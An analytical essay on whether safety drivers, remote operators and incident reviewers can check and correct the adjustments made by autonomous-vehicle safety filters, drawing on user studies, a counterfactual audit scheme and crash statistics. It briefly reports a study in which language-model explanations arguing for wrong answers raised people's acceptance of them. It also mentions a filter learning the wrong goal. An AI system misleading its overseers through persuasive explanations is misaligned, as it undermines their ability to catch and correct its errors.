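The final session, without assistance, was meant to reveal over-reliance. Average lap times got worse in both groups that had just lost their filter, while the group that never had one kept improving. The differences were not statistically significant, so this is at most a hint that the filters had slowed learning. Slower learning is also a different kind of over-reliance from the one that matters for auditing, because a driver who has learned less from practice may still notice when a filter is wrong. Testing whether drivers notice would require introducing deliberate errors into the filter while they are using it.

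### Drivers like more information than they can use

In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang (2024) tested explanations with 39 drivers in a simulated car that drives itself but needs a person to take over when necessary. The simulator had three versions of a speaking assistant, which adapted its explanations to whether the person or the software was driving. None of the participants were remote operators or professional safety drivers.

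Drivers preferred to receive more information, but it may have slowed their braking and steering in response to hazards. Wang describes this as a possible drawback that designers should balance against satisfaction. If the result holds up, asking drivers which explanations they like is a poor way to choose one, because they would favor the most detailed version even though they might react later with it.

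Speech does not always make people drive worse. In Wang's earlier simulator experiment, the 24 participants preferred conversational assistants and also drove better with them. Physical robot assistants drew people's eyes away from the road. So the style and form of an explanation seem to matter, as well as the amount of detail.

A spoken explanation also takes time. A ten-word sentence lasts about four seconds at an ordinary speaking rate, and a car at 30 mph covers about 54 metres in that time. By then, the adjustment being explained may be over and the car may be responding to something else.

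### Does an explanation support oversight or weaken it?

Supporters of live explanations argue that people supervise a system better when they know what it is doing. Bogg and Birrell's participants relied on the messages, and some mistook normal behaviour for a fault when they had too little information. Taking over unnecessarily can also cause harm, as the crashes under Tesla's remote operators show. An explanation that stops someone from interrupting a correct emergency manoeuvre may prevent a collision.

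Critics object that explanations distract people from the road and encourage them to accept whatever the system does. Wang's results give some support to the concern about distraction. The concern about acceptance is consistent with the monitors' readiness to follow the vehicle's messages, but following them is a mistake only if the messages are wrong.

Both sides could be right about the same explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet's filters make 10,000 noticeable adjustments, of which 100 are wrong. In this example, explanations reduce the share of wrong adjustments that safety drivers override from 60 to 50 per cent, and the share of correct adjustments they override from 20 to 5 per cent.

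| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong adjustments that drivers accept | 40 | 50 |
| Correct adjustments that drivers override | 1,980 | 495 |

With the explanations, operators make 1,485 fewer unnecessary takeovers but accept ten more wrong adjustments. The explanations are worth having only if accepting a wrong adjustment is, on average, less than about 150 times as harmful as overriding a correct one. That is probably true of a slightly early touch of the brakes but not of a missed pedestrian. A company that reported only the fall in takeovers would make the explanations look like a clear success.

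None of the experiments above tested trained operators, under the deadline they would face at work, on a mix of correct and wrong adjustments, some unexplained, some explained correctly and some explained falsely. They can show that people use information about a vehicle's state and prefer some designs to others, but not that explanations help anyone catch a wrong adjustment in time.

### Which tasks leave time for a reason

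For some tasks, the available time answers the question without an experiment:

| Task | Time for the decision | Explanation that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver reacting to an emergency | About a second | None, beyond a signal that the car is or is not braking |
| Remote driver while steering | About a second, less the network delay | None |
| Remote driver about to take over a stopped vehicle | Several seconds or more | Why the software could not continue |
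| Remote assistant with one request | About half a minute | The obstacle, the reason for the stop and the proposed path |
| Remote assistant with several requests | Half a minute or less for each | A few words, and which vehicle to help first |
| Remote monitor watching a stopped vehicle | Tens of seconds | The reason for the stop, with updates if it continues |

The tasks that leave operators enough time to read an explanation mostly involve stopped vehicles, but safety filters make many of their adjustments while vehicles are moving. A safety driver who sees a pedestrian ahead should brake whether or not they know why the filter hasn't, and reading a message first would delay them.

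An explanation can still help a driver in a moving vehicle if it comes before the adjustment. A driver who knew the 47.8-metre limit from the car-following example, or who could see the gap shrinking towards it on a display, would expect the car to brake and might notice if it didn't. *Safety with Agency* proposes a similar approach for future work, in which a separate layer gives the driver cues before the filter has to intervene and leaves the controls to them. The researchers expect this layer to reduce over-reliance but have not yet built or tested it.

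## Whether reviewers can spot a wrong adjustment and get it changed

An incident reviewer may have a week to judge an adjustment, but a recording of a car braking doesn't show what would have happened if the car had not braked. Even a reviewer who establishes that the braking was wrong can usually only report it, because other people control the software.

### Three kinds of wrong adjustment

A filter can intervene needlessly, fail to intervene when it should, or make a change of the wrong kind or strength. Braking for a shadow is needless, and letting the car speed up towards the van is a missed intervention. If the car must brake at −2 metres per second squared to avoid the van, −1.4 is too weak, and −5 is too strong if a rule limits extra braking.

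Reviewers have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the filter had acted differently. Braking was needless if the car would have been safe without it, and the filter missed a case if intervening would have kept the car safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how an assessor can reach these two verdicts for a monitor that either allows the policy's command or intervenes. The assessor first fixes a rule that does not depend on the monitor's score, for example that intervention is needed if the policy's command would breach a stated safety condition.

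If the monitor allowed the command and nothing later changed the outcome, the recording shows whether the car breached the condition. If the monitor intervened, its braking may have removed the evidence, so the assessor has to reconstruct the drive without the braking from the data recorded beforehand. Four entries from the paper's invented log, for a car closing on an object ahead, show both cases:

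| Speed | Distance | Closing speed | Monitor | Intervention needed? | Basis | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.9 m/s | 24.6 m | 7.4 m/s | Allowed | No | What happened next | Correct |
| 14.9 m/s | 23.1 m | 7.5 m/s | Intervened | Yes | Reconstruction | Correct |
| 14.8 m/s | 22.4 m | 7.3 m/s | Intervened | No | Reconstruction | Needless |
| 14.5 m/s | 20.9 m | 7.3 m/s | Allowed | Yes | What happened next | Missed |

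In the second and third entries, the car is 3.08 and 3.07 seconds from a collision, but the verdicts are opposite. A reviewer with only these three numbers could not have told the two entries apart and would need the rest of the recording, such as the planned path and the tracks of other vehicles.

The scheme has no category for an intervention of the wrong strength. To judge strength, a reviewer would have to replay the scene with several commands, say 0, −2 and −5, and compare the results with a braking limit set in advance.

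### Replaying a drive that did not happen

Every replay includes an assumption about how other people would have behaved. Suppose a car brakes as it approaches a cyclist at the kerb, and the cyclist crosses in front of it. If an engineer removes the braking from the replay but leaves the cyclist's path as recorded, the simulated car hits the cyclist and the braking looks necessary. But the cyclist may have crossed only because the car slowed down. If the simulated cyclist instead waits when the car keeps its speed, there is no collision and the braking looks unnecessary.

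Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work on public-road data that models such changed responses. They accept that a simulated alternative depends on its model and may not be definitive, but they assume in their own calculations that the verdicts are correct.

People can also judge from recordings whether a system acted correctly. In the US Safety Pilot, a large field trial of warning systems in connected vehicles, researchers recorded vehicle data ten times a second with synchronised video. Analysts later reviewed the records and sorted them into valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and cases where the system correctly gave no alert. A filter is harder to judge than a warning because it changes the command itself, whereas a warning changes the outcome only if the driver responds.

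A log must also record needless and missed interventions separately, even if the assessor only wants the total failure rate. Salako and Muhammad show this with conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the lowest confidence in a reliability claim consistent with the assessor's earlier evidence. In their example, the assessor starts 90 per cent confident that the monitor meets a demanding accuracy target, and needs 95 per cent confidence in a failure limit to accept it.

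As long as the monitor never fails, the level of detail in the log makes no difference. If it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who knows which kind of failure it was may need about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain the lost confidence. At ten decisions a second per vehicle, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles would have to drive non-stop for more than ten years. An assessor who knows only that something failed needs about a thousandth as many decisions. If the starting evidence is weaker, the better-informed assessor can never regain the confidence, because even one needless intervention can be strong evidence against the belief that such failures almost never happen. The accuracy targets are illustrative, but the result means a vague log can make software look more reliable than the evidence justifies.

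### Nineteen justified interventions and a thousand needless ones

Dangerous moments are rare, so most of the interventions a reviewer finds in the log can be wrong even when the filter is rarely wrong overall. Suppose a filter makes one million decisions, about 28 hours of driving at ten a second, and 20 of them need an intervention. If the filter detects 95 per cent of those and wrongly intervenes in 0.1 per cent of the rest, the log will contain 19 correct interventions and about 1,000 wrong ones.

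| | Filter intervened | Filter did not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention needed | 19 | 1 |
| Not needed | about 1,000 | about 999,000 |

In a log of 1,019 interventions, fewer than 2 per cent were justified. A reviewer could be 98 per cent accurate by calling them all needless without looking, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a reviewer.

A conscientious reviewer who judges 80 per cent of each kind of intervention correctly would approve about 15 of the justified ones and 200 of the needless ones. Their "needless" verdicts would almost always be right, but more than nine in ten of their "justified" verdicts would be wrong. Errors in the replays have a similar effect. If simulation wrongly labels 2 per cent of the needless interventions as necessary, that adds 20 cases to the 19 real ones.

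A case where the filter should have intervened but didn't won't appear in the log of interventions. Reviewing a random 10,000 of the decisions in which the filter did nothing would give only a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Reviewers would do better to run a slower, more exact monitor over the whole recording afterwards and review the moments where it disagrees with the filter. They can also check takeovers and near misses. All of these methods require a record of ordinary driving as well as of collisions.

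One braking manoeuvre spans many decisions, so the thousand needless interventions might come from a hundred incidents or fewer. Reviewers would then have less to check, but the ratio of needless to justified braking would stay about the same if both kinds last about equally long.

### What 270 people understood about a shielded agent

Reviewers might sort these cases better with a good explanation of what the filter was doing. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker interfered with its actions. Some versions of the agent had no protection, some had a safety policy that took over when the estimated risk was too high, and others had learned the task and safety together.

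The 270 participants were second-year university students and paid online workers, with 30 for each combination of explanation and protected agent. One explanation gave the expected reward and risk at the most dangerous moments. Another summarised the agent's behaviour in a graph. The third, xSRL, added the reward and risk figures to the graph and could label actions as driven by the task or by safety. Participants answered questions about what the agent would probably do at high risk, why it had acted as it did, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also picked the safer of two agents.

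| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents | Picked the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk figures | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Graph | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| Both (xSRL) | 60% | 77% | 81% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in the last column. The paper's main text does not give the number of answer options for the other two columns. Guessing would give 33 per cent if the question about success was yes-or-no and the other two questions had four options each, but 50 per cent if all three had two options. The 48 per cent for unprotected agents could therefore be well above chance or slightly below it.

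Shefin and colleagues conclude that combining both kinds of information works best. But for protected agents, the combination beat the graph alone by only ten answers out of 270, which could easily be luck, and for unprotected agents it had no advantage. In one group that saw only the figures, just 12 of 30 people picked the safer agent, although its safety policy had held up best under attack.

The graphs also predicted the protected agents' actions correctly only about a third of the time, so a person could understand a graph perfectly and still be wrong about the agent. And participants had watched videos of an agent failing without protection and succeeding with it. Participants were never asked whether a particular intervention had been right, which is what an incident reviewer has to decide.

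### Do explanations help people find errors?

Experiments outside driving have tested more directly whether people can find errors. In a series of experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw how the formula weighted features such as floor area. Two of the apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the formula priced them far too high.

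People who saw a short formula were better at predicting its output. But those who could see inside the formula were worse at correcting the two bad prices, apparently because the extra detail distracted them from the apartments' odd layout. The gap almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartments were unusual. In another experiment, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those shown the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier rounds. For a reviewer of braking incidents, this suggests watching the recording and writing down a verdict before opening the explanation.

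*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat better results from 42 people who worked with a deliberately weakened model of bicycle rentals. The model made odd predictions, such as higher demand in strong wind. Participants identified where it went wrong in about 33 per cent of questions, against 17 per cent for guessing, and their own forecasts beat the model's. A chat assistant helped no more than written guidance. Everyone saw the same explanatory charts, so the study can't show that the charts helped. The model's errors were also probably easier to spot than a wrong control adjustment, because most people know that cyclists dislike wind but few can sense whether a blending weight of 0.34 is too low.

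An explanation that argues for a decision can make people accept it whether or not it is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers by a language model to exam problems that were too hard for them to check. Half of the answers were wrong. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below follow from the paper's accuracy figures:

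| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that it was right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The full reasoning gave the same overall accuracy (60 per cent), so the two-sided version is better only if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. Each row covers only about 25 people, and the drop from 53 to 47 per cent amounts to about six answers.

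Still, accepted errors matter a lot when most of the interventions in a log are needless. If reviewers accepted needless braking at the rates in the table, they would miss 580 of the 1,000 cases if the explanations were one-sided and 470 if they were two-sided. A two-sided explanation of a braking incident might read "the van's wheels had turned towards the road, but it had not moved for ten seconds".

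*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on flawed chains of reasoning and found that they were worst at noticing missing steps. A reviewer may therefore catch a false reason for braking more easily than a true but incomplete one, such as an explanation that mentions the car ahead but leaves out the pedestrian. The study also found that people who trusted the model more detected fewer errors.

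Reviewers may also need to recognise that a filter has learned the wrong goal, for example to avoid takeovers instead of collisions. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals, one of which was to lose lives quickly. They asked 100 people to identify each agent's goal from an explanation:

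| Explanation | Goals identified (25% by guessing) |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

People shown the expected rewards did better than chance mainly because only the life-losing agent had negative ones. People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with how often they were right. With descriptions of the next action, more confident answers were less accurate.

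Comparisons between cases have given more encouraging results. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), non-experts examined a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. Showing people altered scenes in which the agent would have acted differently raised the share who identified the flaw from 57 to 90 per cent. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) likewise found that well-chosen comparison examples helped non-experts judge whether a classification was correct.

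Reviewers can also find comparisons by searching. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that agents take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, too many to explain one by one. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people instead use menus to specify how a clip of simulated highway driving should begin and end, and the software finds matching clips. According to Rachum and colleagues, a user study found that such queries made people better at identifying faulty behaviour. A reviewer could use a similar tool to find every time the car braked with nothing in its lane.

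Rachum and colleagues also propose a tougher test of explanations, which measures whether they help someone repair a broken agent. They plan to plant faults such as a drifting sensor, give an AI coding agent one explanation method at a time, and measure how well the repaired agent performs. A control group will get no explanations. The researchers have not yet run the test, and results for a coding agent may not carry over to human reviewers.

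### Could crash statistics replace the audit?

If individual verdicts are this hard to reach, counting crashes instead may be better. The public mainly wants to know whether the cars hurt people, and at least one company now has a large record. Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. By its own comparison with human drivers, they had 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused injury (841 fewer) and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death (55 fewer).

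The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, independently examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It also found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

Crash counts have advantages over an audit of adjustments. They include crashes that follow a missed intervention, which a log of interventions leaves out. They do not require anyone to simulate a cyclist's reaction, and a plausible but false explanation cannot influence them. Analysts can also break them down by type of crash. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. Crash counts are much stronger evidence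 than well-explained interventions for deciding whether the fleet as a whole should be on the road.

Waymo's crash record is weaker evidence of whether last month's update made the filter worse. Waymo's percentages imply that its fleet has had about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Quartz (2026) gives the total up to March as over 220 million miles, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million in the next three months. At the long-run rate, Waymo would expect about half a serious crash in those three months. If an update doubled the rate, it would expect about one, with a one-in-three chance of seeing none. Less severe crashes give a faster signal. The fleet has had about 78 crashes in which an airbag deployed, or around 14 per quarter, so a doubling would probably show up within three months, but a rise of 10 per cent would not.

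Frequent updates make this harder because each new version starts with no miles of its own. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the periods between significant software updates, although they cite methods that carry some earlier evidence forward. New companies have even less evidence to draw on. A million miles without a serious crash would prove very little, because only 0.2 serious crashes would be expected over that distance at the human rate implied by Waymo's figures.

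Averages can also hide local problems. In the insurers' study, Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, despite the good overall result. Analysts quoted by Quartz note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

Finally, crash counts measure the car as a whole. If the driving policy improved while the filter got worse, the total could still fall. Needless braking rarely causes a crash, so most of the 1,000 needless interventions in the example would never appear in the statistics. If crashes rose at night, engineers would know that something was wrong in the dark, but they would have to look at individual adjustments to find out whether to retrain the policy, raise the filter's threshold or repair a sensor.

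### Who may change the parameter?

Suppose a reviewer has shown that the car brakes for shadows. If the fault is in a readable setting, such as a braking threshold, an engineer can change it. If the fault is in a neural network, which has no single parameter for shadows, engineers would have to retrain it with corrected examples or add a rule that overrides its output. Until the fix is ready, the company can keep the cars off the affected roads.

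A reviewer would normally recommend the change, an engineer would make it, and someone responsible for safety would approve it. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, sets requirements for managing such changes. In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, manufacturers must assess whether an update affects an approved system and go back to the approval authority if it does. The United States has no such approval step because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

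Learning during a drive can bypass all of these people, as happens when a takeover changes RAIL's shield selector. The signed limits that Qin and colleagues propose would at least show who allowed the software to adjust itself that far.

Testing the change requires the same verdicts as finding the fault. Suppose the company raises the filter's threshold. On the same million decisions, needless interventions fall from 1,000 to 200, and detection of real danger falls from 95 to 90 per cent, so the filter catches 18 of the 20 dangerous cases instead of 19. A test that replayed only the logged interventions would show 800 improvements and one newly missed danger. Judging whether the change is worthwhile requires knowing what happened in the missed case, and one case is far too few to estimate the new detection rate.

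The company would need about 430 dangerous cases for each version to have a good chance of distinguishing a 95 per cent detection rate from a 90 per cent rate if it tested the versions on separate drives. It would need fewer if it ran both on the same recordings. If dangerous cases occur 20 times per million decisions, collecting 430 takes about 600 hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles can do that in minutes, but someone must then find the cases among more than 21 million decisions and judge them.

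The tests must also include scenes that resemble the fault. A filter retrained to ignore shadows might start to ignore pedestrians in dark clothes. Engineers can first run the new version in "shadow mode", where it computes commands that the car does not execute, and then release it to a few vehicles at a time. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the reliability assessment at each stage and after every later update. Shadow mode shows when the new filter would have braked, but whether braking would have helped is again a counterfactual question.

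There is some evidence that when people find a fault, they can use the diagnosis directly to fix it. Rachum and colleagues mention a method, LEGIBLE, that found and fixed weaknesses in a simulated highway agent without retraining it, and raised its reward by up to 273 per cent. However, a higher reward in a simulator does not establish that a car is safer.

### What an operator can do with a report

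A safety driver or remote assistant may notice a fault long before it shows up in statistics. Under section 30171 of title 49 of the US Code, a vehicle manufacturer, parts supplier or dealership cannot legally punish an employee for reporting a safety defect, though this protection may not cover a remote assistant who works for an outside staffing firm. Under section 30162, any interested person can petition NHTSA to investigate a possible defect, and the agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days. Neither section entitles a driver or assistant to see the log or have the parameter changed.

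Within a company, an operator's report has little effect unless a named person has to answer it. The operator also needs to learn the outcome, since someone who reports the same needless braking ten times without a reply will probably stop reporting it. A company could check whether its process works by counting how many confirmed faults reappear in later versions.

Operators also need to be able to report a fault without incriminating themselves. Since 1976, US pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA instead of the aviation regulator. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A similar arrangement would help a remote assistant who approved a bad plan and later realised the display was misleading.

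### Blame for what the operator could not control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when the system fails, which protects the system and its makers even when that person had little control over what happened.

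After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The case only partly fits Elish's description. The driver could not have known that the software was suppressing its own braking, but she could have watched the road. She can be held responsible for not watching the road without also having to answer for the suppressed braking.

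Claiming that operators can audit adjustments could make misplaced blame more likely. If a company tells its safety drivers that they can see and override every change, it can later argue that a driver who did nothing accepted the change. RAIL already counts the absence of a takeover as a success for the shield, and the same log entry could serve as evidence against a driver who had half a second to object.

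A fair inquiry would establish what the operator could see, how long they had to respond and whether they had the authority to intervene. That requires a record of the vehicle's commands and a recording of the operator's screen, like the ones May Mobility makes. The recording could show whether the operator overlooked an obstacle or the obstacle never appeared on the screen.
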